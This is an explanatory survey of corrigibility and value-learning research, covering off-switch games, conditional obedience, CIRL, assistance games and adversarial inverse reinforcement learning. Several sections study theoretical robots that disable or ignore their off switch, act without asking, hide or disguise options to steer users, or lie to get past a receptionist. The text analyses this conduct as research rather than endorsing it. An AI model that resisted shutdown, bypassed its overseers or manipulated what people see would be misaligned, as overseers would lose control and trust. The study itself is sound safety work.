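Real operators make mistakes, so suppose the operator chooses wrongly with probability e. Good shortcuts then contribute 6(1 − e), and bad ones that the operator wrongly allows contribute −4e, so deferring is worth 6 − 10e. This beats acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 90% sure that the shortcut is good, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 − 10e, so the limit falls to 0.1. In this example, the robot should defer exactly when the operator is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it acted.

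A robot with no doubt about the action therefore has no reason to defer to anyone who might err. Sometimes this is what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain also has no reason to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a robot that estimates the person's preferences from what they communicate. If the person is imperfect, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

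The chance of error need not be fixed. Under the noisy-rationality model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derived the exact limit for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With β as the person's rationality, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives when

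|μ| ≤ βσ² / 2

If the robot expects the action to be worth 2 and β is 1, it should defer if σ is at least 2. If β is 0.1, σ must be at least 6.3.

In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, rather than when it was as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

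### How easily the incentive disappears

When the robot is fairly confident, it gains little from deferring, so a small complication can make deferring the worse choice. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), an assistant considers booking a hotel for Alice. By its estimate, the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −10 to 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and deferring 40.5. Neth points out that the assistant might mishear her answer. On these numbers, an error rate above about 1.2% would make booking without her approval the better choice.

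Freedman and Gleave also showed in 2022 that the main results require asking for feedback to carry no penalty, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In the courtyard the robot gains 4 by deferring, so it should act alone if the penalty for waiting is more than 4. In Alice's case a penalty of 0.6 would be enough to justify acting alone.

Neth's other objection is that the proof assumes the machine maximises expected reward and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and a machine that recognises it might update wrongly can sometimes rationally refuse free information. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, which many people would consider a sensible precaution, can also sometimes rationally refuse it. These arguments remove the guarantee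 that the machine will defer, but they do not show how often it would refuse to in practice.

A more practical problem is that the robot may have sources of information other than the operator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot might disable its switch, consult another source and then decide for itself. If the residents post their funerals online, the robot can get the full 6 without the operator. The incentive to defer therefore lasts only while the operator knows something useful that the robot can't find out more easily elsewhere.

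Agrawal and colleagues proved that two machines that would each defer to a person when acting alone will also defer when acting together, if the values of their actions sum. If the actions interact in other ways, machines may stop deferring when they act as a group.

### Obedience to imperfect people

A robot that keeps learning will eventually understand its operator's preferences well enough to recognise some orders as mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analysed what the robot should do then. In the paper's model, a person gives an order at each step, and the robot uses the orders to estimate the person's reward before deciding whether to obey.

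Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model is correct, the best robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that this best robot always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it comes to follow orders only when they are optimal. Less rational people eventually gain more from such a robot, though it takes longer to learn from their noisier orders. Milli and colleagues see this as an argument for some disobedience. In their example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow but should not let a child accidentally switch it to manual driving.

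The result reverses when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose our delivery robot has no feature for wet cement, and its operator orders it to take a longer route around some. No reward in the robot's model can explain the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and drives through the cement. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed, so it is safer to include too many features than too few.

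The robot's method of estimating the person's reward also matters. One method is to choose the reward that makes the orders most probable, ignoring prior beliefs. A robot using this method obeys the first order it receives if any reward in its model could justify it, and its decisions don't depend on how rational it assumes the person to be. Milli and colleagues used the first property to design a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks how often it would have chosen the ordered action after learning from that order alone. Unless it would nearly always have done so, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results for robots whose models lacked features and did no harm to the others. However, the simulated people all followed the noisy-rationality formula, and the tasks had no ethical content.

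### Carey's objection

The test can detect only some kinds of error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the error is in the robot's formula for turning what it knows about a person into a reward. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one, which is worth 2 for half of people and −50 for the other half. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the robot calculates the −50 as +54.

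A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because it values that action at either 2 or 54. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the person would be better off without the robot. An ordinary off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because being off is worth only 0. Even if the robot correctly infers from the person's protests that they belong to the second group, its formula then values the risky action at 54.

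If the robot has to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys. This is worth 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that can find a route where the switch doesn't work will take it. Carey considers two ways of discouraging this:

- *A large reward for shutting down.* The robot now obeys, but it also shuts down when it is working properly, and is useless.
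- *A reward equal to what the robot expects to earn by carrying on.* This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot something. If avoiding it brings even a slight benefit, the robot will do so.

Carey also constructs a case in which the test of Milli and colleagues fails. The robot records two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. It predicts every order perfectly, passes the test, and from then on always performs the bad action. If the good action was to shut down, the robot permanently ignores the off switch.

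Carey chose these numbers to show that such failures are possible, so they don't show how common the failures would be. But people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, and the theorem about deference assumes that the robot's prior and reward formula are right. Milli and Carey disagree less than *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) suggests when it presents them as opponents in a debate over whether a CIRL agent's conditional obedience is "a feature" or "a bug". Milli and colleagues consider it almost certain that robots' models of people will be wrong, and recommend erring towards obedience for now. Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong, and thinks that a CIRL framework could include one.

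*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also favours keeping safety separate from the task. It proves that no single reward can make an agent meet five standard criteria for corrigibility across a whole class of environments in which the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. It instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a safety requirement.

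### When each side sees only part of the situation

In the courtyard, the operator knew everything relevant. Often the robot will have seen things that the person has not. Garber and colleagues show that this can give the robot a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

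| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer with the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer with the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system, where the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on the new one, where it is worth 2 on average. The overall average is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs code written for the old system without asking and defers only about code written for the new one, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The person then also knows that any code the assistant asks about was written for the new system.

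If the person knows everything the assistant knows, always deferring is optimal, as in the original game. Between the extremes, the effects of information are hard to predict. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the person exactly which version they had raised the average payoff from 1 to 4/3 but made the assistant defer less. Letting the assistant send short messages can also make it defer less, although an assistant that can report everything it has seen can always defer without lowering the payoff.

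By definition, the assistant in this model bypasses the person only when doing so increases the person's expected payoff. Garber and colleagues warn that this payoff may not capture everything the person wants. If it doesn't, the assistant may act against the person's wishes without giving them a chance to object.

An assistant may also have reasons to limit what the person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, identify three, again for an assistant that shares the person's goals:

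- *To pass on what it knows.* A person is choosing from a list of software versions. The assistant knows which ones will work but can't say so, so it hides the others.
- *To find out what the person wants.* A person is choosing between two computers of the same type. The assistant makes one look like a different type, because the choice will then reveal which type the person prefers.
- *To prevent mistakes.* One of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better. A noisily rational person with β at 1 earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because they make more mistakes when the difference looks small.

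Free communication from the assistant removes the first reason, and communication in both directions removes the second. The third can arise even when neither side has private information to communicate. Emmons and colleagues prefer "interference" to "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. But a user who doesn't know the policy and takes a disguised computer at face value would still be misled. An assistance game has no separate rule about honesty, so misleading people counts against the assistant only to the extent that their reward function penalises it.

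### Correcting a robot in one step

People often want to redirect a robot rather than stop it, and a robot that is confident about the wrong goal can prevent this too. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) illustrates this with a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

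Suppose the person wants A, but the robot initially gives A a probability of only 20%. The person puts a block at the side. An ordinary IRL robot reasons that someone who wanted A would certainly do this, while someone who wanted B would do it half the time. Its probability for A rises to one third, so it still expects B and puts its own block on top. If the person had started with a block on top, the robot would have been certain of B and put its block at the side, so they build B either way. In general, if the robot starts with probability b for A, one move at the side can raise this to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot believes the person to be. If b is below one third, the person has no move that leads to A.

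The proposed solution is for each player to reason one step further. A person who wants B and knows how the ordinary robot thinks will put the block on top, because this rules out A and makes the robot less likely to respond wrongly. A robot that expects such a person therefore takes a block at the side as proof that the person wants A, and adds its own block at the side, whatever it believed before.

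Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round gives the best possible pair of policies for the whole game, under certain conditions:

- *Separate signals.* The reasoning must give each goal its own move or moves, with no overlap.
- *Free signals.* Signalling a goal must not cost the players any reward.
- *Rational players.* The theorem describes the limit in which both players are perfectly rational.
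- *Shared knowledge.* Both players know the possible goals and the robot's initial probabilities.

When the conditions hold, the time needed to find the policies grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has. The office supplies game from the original CIRL paper does not meet them, because a person with a slight preference for staples has to give up 0.02 in reward to signal it.

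The robot is corrigible in the sense that the person can steer it to any goal on its list. This is different from accepting shutdown, and it doesn't help if the right goal is missing from the list. The method also relies on the person knowing the code. Someone who doesn't know it, wants B and happens to start at the side will get the wrong shape, whereas the ordinary robot in the example would have built B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that greater responsiveness gives people more control even when the robot's model of them is inaccurate. They tested the method only by calculating the robot's beliefs in the block game, so it is still unknown whether real people would find the code natural.

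### Several people with different values

All these results involve one person, whose reward the robot shares. If a robot serves several people who disagree, it has to pursue some combination of their rewards. Each person still wants it to pursue their own, which gives them a reason to mislead it.

Suppose two operators are teaching the delivery robot how much room to leave when it passes pedestrians, and the robot adopts the average of their demonstrations. One operator thinks 2 metres is right and the other thinks 1 metre is. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot leaves 1.5 metres. If the second operator brushes past people at 0 metres instead, the average falls to the 1 metre that operator wants. The first can respond by demonstrating 4 metres, which brings the average back to 2, but then neither demonstration shows a distance that either operator thinks is right.

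*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that the maximum-entropy method has this weakness because it fits a reward to the average features of all the demonstrations. A computer can quickly work out the most effective exaggeration. Changing the method would not solve the problem in general. Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that any procedure that never rewards strategic behaviour must either let one person decide, allow only two possible outcomes, or choose at random between procedures of these kinds.

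Fickinger and colleagues suggest giving demonstrations direct consequences that matter to the people demonstrating. If the second operator has to make real deliveries while demonstrating, and dislikes colliding with people, the operator has a reason not to exaggerate. They prove that honesty is everyone's best strategy once people care enough about the direct results of their demonstrations compared with what the robot does later. Direct results that matter less than this still help. When three people vote on three options, for a third of the preferences a voter could have, the best vote depends on how the others vote. This falls to a ninth if voting for an option also has direct consequences that matter as much as the result.

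Robots are useful largely because they keep working long after people have taught them. Because the teaching affects a robot's behaviour for so long, a single operator has good reason to teach carefully, but operators who disagree have good reason to exaggerate their preferences.

Even if the operators were completely honest, the robot would still need a rule for combining their values. Suppose one policy is worth 10 to the first operator and 0 to the second, while another is worth 4 to each. A robot that maximises the total chooses the first policy, and one that prioritises whoever is worst off chooses the second. The operators' behaviour is evidence of what each wants, but it can't show which rule is fair. Fickinger and colleagues assume that the robot should maximise the total. MORAL, a method for combining demonstrators' conflicting values, uses further preference comparisons to decide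 how to weigh them, so the weighting depends on whoever makes the comparisons.

Adding up rewards also requires a common scale. Multiplying one operator's reward by ten does not change which behaviour is best for that operator, but it makes their wishes count ten times as much in the total. This is another form of reward ambiguity, and with two people it can change which behaviour has the highest total reward. Somebody also has to decide whose rewards to include, because some of the people affected, such as the passenger at the bus stop, never steer the robot.

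## Theory and tests of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) needs only recordings of what a person did, whereas CIRL needs a person present to teach or correct the machine. Most of AIRL's theory concerns whether a reward learned in one place will still work in another. This matters for the delivery robot, which may learn to be considerate on one street and then have to work on many others.

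### Generative adversarial training

The contest in AIRL comes from *generative adversarial training*, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 to produce realistic data such as images. One program, the generator, makes samples, and another, the classifier, receives both real and generated samples and estimates the probability that each is real. They train in turns, so the classifier gets better at spotting generated samples while the generator gets better at making samples that pass for real.

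For any given generator, the best possible classifier is

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

where the two p's are the frequencies of x among the real and the generated samples. If striped cats make up 3% of the real pictures and 1% of the generated ones, the classifier should give a striped cat a 75% chance of being real. The generator can then do better by making more striped cats. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sketches the proof that the contest has only one resting point, where the generated samples have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. At that point the best classifier answers 50% every time. In practice, training may never get there.

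In 2016, Ho and Ermon applied the idea to behaviour in *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL). The generator is an agent's policy, and the real samples are steps from an expert's demonstrations. The agent uses reinforcement learning to make its steps look like the expert's. GAIL produces a policy but no reward. As Fu and colleagues point out, its classifier ends up giving 0.5 for every action in every state, so it contains no information about what the expert was trying to achieve.

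Finn and colleagues proposed a classifier structured so that a reward could be extracted from it. Their classifier classified whole trips, and the version that Fu and colleagues built overfitted and gave the agent little useful guidance. AIRL keeps the structure but classifies single steps.

### The AIRL algorithm

AIRL starts with a set of demonstrations and an untrained policy, and then repeats four steps:

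1. *Collect behaviour.* The agent acts under its current policy, and the algorithm records what it does.
2. *Train the classifier* to tell the expert's steps from the agent's.
3. *Turn the classifier's output into a reward*, log D − log(1 − D), which is high for steps that look like the expert's.
4. *Improve the policy* on this reward, using any standard reinforcement learning method.

The classifier has the form

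D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's current policy takes action a in state s. The algorithm already has this number, so training the classifier changes only f. Substituting the formula into step 3 gives a reward of f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

Suppose the operator goes round the bus stop with probability 0.8, and the untrained robot does so with probability 0.2. For a trip that goes round, a perfect classifier outputs a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 that the operator made it. The robot's reward for going round is log 0.8 − log 0.2 = log 4, or about 1.39. Its reward for driving through is about −1.39, so the robot starts going round more often.

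The robot ends up going round on 80% of trips rather than every time. In this example f is log 0.8 for going round, and the reward falls as the robot's own probability of going round rises. A robot that always went round would get log 0.8 − log 1, or about −0.22, on each trip, while one that goes round on 80% of trips gets 0, the most it can get. AIRL therefore reproduces the operator's lapses as well as good habits.

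The classifier's output is now 0.5 for both actions, as it would be in GAIL, but f is still log 0.8 for one action and log 0.2 for the other. The advantage of the special structure is that the agent's part of the formula is known, so the remaining part, f, describes the expert.

A classifier trained only against the latest policy can lose what it learned from earlier, worse behaviour. Fu and colleagues reduce this problem by also training it on the agent's behaviour from the previous 20 rounds.

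### Why the first version fails elsewhere

If training succeeds, f equals the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking each action. For an expert who follows the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1, this is the action's *advantage*, which measures how good the action is compared with the overall value of the state. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, points out that economists have extracted the same information from records of people's choices since the 1990s, without adversarial training.

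The advantage shows that the operator prefers to go round at this bus stop, but not whether the operator dislikes pushing people or likes what comes after the detour. f is a reward mixed with potential shaping, and the mixture depends on where each action leads in the training environment.

Fu and colleagues use a three-state example to show the harm this can do. Applied to our robot, the example starts in a lobby with two doors. The left door leads to a room where the robot gets a reward of 1, and the right door to a room where it gets −1. It then returns to the lobby and chooses again. A shaped reward could give 1 for choosing the left door, −1 for choosing the right one, and 0 inside the rooms. Both rewards make the robot go left every time. If somebody swaps the rooms, a robot with the true reward switches to the right door, while a robot with the shaped reward keeps going left and gets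 a true reward of −1 on every visit.

A test in the original building would never reveal this. On their project page, Fu and colleagues compare such a test to "testing on your training set" and give the example of a robot that moves from a laboratory to a home.

Their solution is to split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g depends only on the current state, not on the action, and the other two terms have exactly the form of potential shaping. In the lobby, g can therefore reward the robot for being in one room or the other, but not for choosing the left door. The function h can account for the left door's appeal by giving a high value to the room behind it. After training, the designer keeps g, discards h and lets the robot plan again in the new surroundings.

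### When AIRL recovers the true reward

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same best behaviour as the true reward under every set of dynamics in question. They state two theorems about this, for cases in which the true reward depends only on the state:

- *State-only rewards transfer.* If the training environment is "decomposable", and a learned state-only reward makes the expert's policy optimal there, the learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics.
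- *Only state-only rewards transfer everywhere.* If a learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics, it must depend only on the state.

A further result shows that, in AIRL, if the environment is deterministic and decomposable and training finds the best possible f, then g equals the true reward plus a constant.

An environment is *decomposable* if every state is linked to every other, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if the robot could reach either of them in one move from the same starting state.

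A robot that patrols a square grid, and has to move to a neighbouring square at every step, fails this condition. If we colour the grid like a checkerboard, every move changes the colour of the robot's square, so white squares are never linked to black ones. Suppose γ is 0.9, and we add 9 to the reward of every white square and subtract 10 from that of every black one. For a patrol that starts on white, the changes cancel over each pair of steps, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. A patrol that starts on black loses 10 in total, whatever route it takes. The change never affects which route is best, so demonstrations cannot reveal it. But if the robot later becomes able to stand still, it can stay on a white square and collect an extra 9 at every step.

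According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adding a "stay" action makes such a grid decomposable. It is less clear whether more realistic environments are decomposable. Fu and colleagues say that all their test environments are, whereas the primer leaves this unresolved for standard simulated-robot tasks. Decomposability alone also does not guarantee that the reward can be recovered. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the example of an expert with only one available action, whose behaviour reveals nothing about the reward even if the environment is decomposable.

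Random dynamics cause another problem. Fu and colleagues state their first theorem for any dynamics, but the primer requires them to be deterministic, and a small example shows why. Suppose that for each trip the robot can take a quiet street, or a market street that is equally likely to be empty or crowded. The operator values the quiet street at 0, the empty market at 2 and the crowded market at −2. Both choices are worth 0 on average, so the operator picks each half the time, exactly like someone who doesn't care about crowds. The environment is decomposable, because the robot can reach all three situations from any of them. Yet if the robot can later time its trips to meet or avoid crowds, the operator's reward and the indifferent person's reward lead to different behaviour.

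The general reason, according to Kang, is that choices reveal only the average value of what might follow. A variant of AIRL that estimates this average makes the formula consistent with random outcomes, but it still needs an environment varied enough to rule out coincidences like the one in the market. Kang concludes that AIRL is guaranteed to recover a reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches its exact equilibrium. The last condition is hard to count on because nothing ensures that training the classifier and the agent against each other will converge.

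Even the added constant is harmless only if it applies after a trip ends as well as during it. The primer warns that many implementations treat the reward after the end as zero. A positive constant then encourages the robot to prolong the trip, and a negative one encourages it to finish quickly, whatever else it has learned. In one common benchmark, a simulated hopping robot can look competent if it just gets a fixed reward for every moment before it falls over. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm has learned what the expert valued.

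### Lies and broken promises

Although these results are not about ethics, they limit which norms AIRL can be relied on to learn. The guarantee covers rewards that depend only on the state. A norm against injuring people meets this condition if the state includes whether anyone is hurt, but norms about how an outcome comes about generally do not.

Suppose our robot needs to get past a receptionist. It can wait for permission, or it can falsely say that it already has permission. If the state records only where everyone is and who has the parcel, both methods end in the same state, with the robot upstairs, and a state-only reward must give that state the same score. The reward can penalise the robot for the time it spends waiting but not for lying. Breaking a promise raises the same difficulty, because whether an action breaks a promise depends on what the robot said earlier.

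The designer could let g depend on actions so that it penalises the lie directly. But then the shaping ambiguity returns, and the learned penalty may partly reflect what usually happened after lies in the training environment. For example, a robot that learned to be honest where receptionists checked every claim might lie where nobody checks.

The alternative is to put the relevant history into the state, for example by adding a marker that shows whether the robot has deceived anyone. The theorem then covers the norm, but the designer cannot simply record everything. If each state contained the robot's entire past, only one earlier state could lead to it, so states with different pasts would never be linked and the environment would no longer be decomposable. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which facts about the past matter morally, even though much of the appeal of learning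 from demonstrations was that nobody would have to write such a list.

Economists instead resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one action is already known in every state, which allows rewards to depend on actions. Kang gives the example of a study of when to replace bus engines, where the model included the cost of a new engine, so it did not have to be learned. When this known reward, the *anchor*, is combined with the dynamics and the discount factor, the expert's choices determine the reward of every other action, even in environments with chance. Choosing an anchor for a robot among people involves an ethical judgement. A natural choice would be to give doing nothing a reward of zero, but doing nothing is not morally neutral if the robot is blocking a wheelchair ramp.

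### The altered maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested their theory in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where one state gave a reward of 1. State-only AIRL recovered this reward, and a robot that used it behaved optimally after the dynamics changed. The version with rewards on actions learned a shaped reward, and a robot that used this reward did only slightly better than acting at random after the change.

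They then tried two harder tasks in simulation. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a target. During training it has to pass a wall on the left, and during the test it has to pass on the right. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and the test disables and shrinks its two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better:

| Method | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
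|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, original policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did nearly as well as the true one. The other methods kept sending the point down the old path, which was now blocked. On the ant task, of the methods that learned from demonstrations, only state-only AIRL produced forward movement. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a movement that was not in the expert demonstrations. Its score was still less than half the score achieved with the true reward.

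When nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL had little advantage. With 50 demonstrations of the healthy ant, GAIL scored 1,359 and AIRL with rewards on actions scored 1,239, while the expert scored 1,538. Restricting the reward to states could also lower AIRL's score, which fell from 1,840 to 892 on a running task called Half-Cheetah. A designer who wants a reward that transfers may therefore have to accept worse imitation in the original environment.

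The demonstrations came from trained policies rather than people, and nobody in the simulations could be harmed. These policies were close to the ideal expert that the theory assumes. Research on adversarial imitation has found synthetic demonstrations to be a poor substitute for human ones. The tests are good evidence that separating reward from shaping can help when surroundings change, but they are no evidence that AIRL can extract moral norms from human conduct.

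### Later tests of transfer

Other researchers have reproduced the main comparison, but not always the original success. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reran AIRL on similar tasks. The state-only version scored −8.07 in the maze and 175.5 on the ant, compared with −19.28 and 46.1 for the version with rewards on actions. The paper's own method, EAIRL, did better than both, with −7.01 and 348.4, although its rewards also depend on actions. This suggests that the state-only restriction is not always necessary for the changes a designer expects. The result is consistent with the theorem that only state-only rewards transfer everywhere, because a maze with a moved wall is just one of the possible changes.

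*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported less success. Its version of AIRL reached the target in the altered maze, though results varied widely between runs, but it could not relearn to walk with the altered ant. The paper suggests that the particular leg lengths in the original experiment may have made relearning easier. MORAL's developers also found that performance fell when they reused AIRL rewards.

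Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that failures like these come from the reinforcement learning method used inside AIRL and not from AIRL itself. They replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix P, which contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy:

rank(P − I) = (number of states) − 1

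where I is the identity matrix. This means roughly that the expert's policy does not leave the robot trapped in one of several separate regions. Zhang and colleagues show that if the transition probabilities are drawn at random, large environments almost always satisfy it.

However, the condition, as they state it, is not sufficient. A patrol that loops round every square of the checkerboard satisfies it, but demonstrations there still cannot rule out a bonus for white squares. Random transitions are also a poor model of streets, where a robot can move only to nearby places.

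The practical advice in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) doesn't depend on this theorem. The paper recommends learning the reward with PPO, which trains only on the current policy's behaviour, and then training in the new environment with SAC, which reuses older experience and so needs less new data. It tested combinations of the two methods on mazes and on simulated ants with disabled or lengthened legs. In one group of tests, the two combinations that used PPO to learn the reward beat the alternatives, while those that used SAC for this step did poorly. So at least some of the failures may be engineering problems, even if the theoretical limits remain.

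### Demonstrations in more than one place

A more direct solution is to watch the expert in several environments. In the lobby example, one demonstration after the rooms have swapped would rule out a bonus for going left, because the expert would now take the right-hand door.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how different the environments have to be for a recovered reward to transfer. Earlier conditions assumed that the learner knows the exact probability of the expert taking each action. They show that these conditions don't guarantee transfer when the learner has only a finite set of demonstrations. They prove that two sufficiently different environments can still be enough for transfer under any change, and that one environment can be enough for small changes. For our robot,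 moving to a street with slightly wider pavements would be a small change, while moving to a hospital corridor would be a large one.

This approach also eases the problem with lies, because the reward doesn't have to depend on states alone. Villin and colleagues' method for choosing where the expert should demonstrate next learns weights on features of both states and actions, which could include whether the robot is saying something false. The method first cycles through the available environments until its estimate is reliable, then picks the one that would reveal most about the weights still uncertain. Under its assumptions, the loss from using the learned reward after n rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

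Someone still has to supply the list of features, and the environments have to differ in the right way. For example, to show whether the expert dislikes lying or only dislikes getting caught, the demonstrations would need to include environments where receptionists check claims and environments where they don't.

### Adversarial rewards for language models

Researchers applied adversarial reward learning to small language models before 2022, and have recently returned to it with much larger ones. Much of the interest comes from the limits of other kinds of feedback. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that only some tasks have answers that a program can check, and that preference comparisons can be noisy, ambiguous and expensive. In *Alignment from Demonstration*, Sun and van der Schaar train a reward model on expert answers instead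 of comparisons.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) goes further by training both sides of the adversarial contest. A language model learns to write answers like an expert's, while a critic learns to tell the model's answers from the expert's. Both learn to reason through reinforcement learning, without a program that checks whether an answer is right. The method, called RARO, uses a single model for both roles.

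*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), part of the same line of work, contrasts RARO with AIRL-S, a 2025 method that uses an adversarial reward for reasoning steps. AIRL-S learns this reward from reasoning that led to correct answers and combines it with a separate reward for a correct final answer.

These adversarial methods aim to improve reasoning, and their results on it are not evidence about ethical behaviour. An ethical task would need requests where the answer that best serves the user harms somebody else, along with demonstrations from people who handled the conflict well. Even then, the critic would reward answers for resembling those people's answers, and a model might learn to copy their considerate tone more easily than to take other people's interests into account.

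Language has an advantage over the robot's pavement because a language model's state is usually the whole text so far, which includes every lie and promise in the conversation. Adding a word is also deterministic. But keeping the whole text breaks decomposability, as before, because each text has only one possible predecessor. AIRL's theorem therefore cannot guarantee that a reward learned from expert answers is free of shaping.

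This may do little harm within a single answer, since adding a word always works the same way. In a conversation, however, the dynamics include the other person's replies, which differ between users. If experts at a complaints desk often apologise because apologies calm their customers, a model could learn to value the apology itself and keep apologising to a caller who needs an ambulance.

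## Simulated ethical tasks

The maze and ant simulations used to test AIRL included no one who could be harmed. In other simulations, a machine's goal conflicts with a norm or someone's welfare, but few of these use IRL.

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched seven databases for work that applies reinforcement learning to machine ethics, the study of how machines can behave ethically. They found 605 papers and kept either 62 or 48 (the review gives both totals). They list seven under "Inverse RL and variants", three of them purely theoretical, and 13 under multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent balances several rewards. The count of seven is too low because it leaves out policy orchestration and MORAL, two methods that use IRL but appear under the multi-objective heading.

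CIRL hardly appears in the review by Vishwanath and colleagues. They name two papers in which a machine's ethics come from a "co-operative human". One is theoretical, and in the other, by Fisac and colleagues, a robot chef learns which meals its owner likes. Vishwanath and colleagues consider this closer to learning preferences than to learning ethics. They also mistakenly describe adversarial IRL as using human experts in an adversarial role.

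*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) is a non-exhaustive survey of the wider field. It lists six reinforcement learning papers and has no category for IRL. Neither survey reports how many studies had human participants, and even an experiment with physical robots may have none. For example, Zhong and colleagues describe an experiment in which Vanderelst and Winfield used two humanoid robots, one of which played the role of the human.

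Both surveys found the testing weak. Few teams used the same test environment, and according to Vishwanath and colleagues, most compared their system with one that was not designed to behave ethically.

### Two early methods

Wu and Lin introduced *ethics shaping* in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017). The method adds an ethics reward to the agent's ordinary task reward. As *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) explains, this reward is positive for ethical decisions, negative for unethical ones and zero when ethics is not at stake. The method classifies decisions using a policy learned from human data, on the assumption that most human behaviour is ethical. Unlike potential shaping, ethics shaping is meant to change which behaviour earns the most reward.

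Wu and Lin tested the method in three simulations of everyday situations, called Grab a Milk, Driving and Avoiding, and Driving and Rescuing. The agents could make more good decisions, such as saving people, than the human policy they had learned from. Wu and Lin attribute this to reinforcement learning, which planned the whole task, whereas the human data gave only local guidance. The agents also remained competitive with agents that had no ethical reward at the task itself.

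The weak point of ethics shaping is its assumption about human behaviour, because the method cannot distinguish a common habit from a good one. If most couriers on a street push through the queue at the bus stop, ethics shaping would reward our delivery robot for pushing too.

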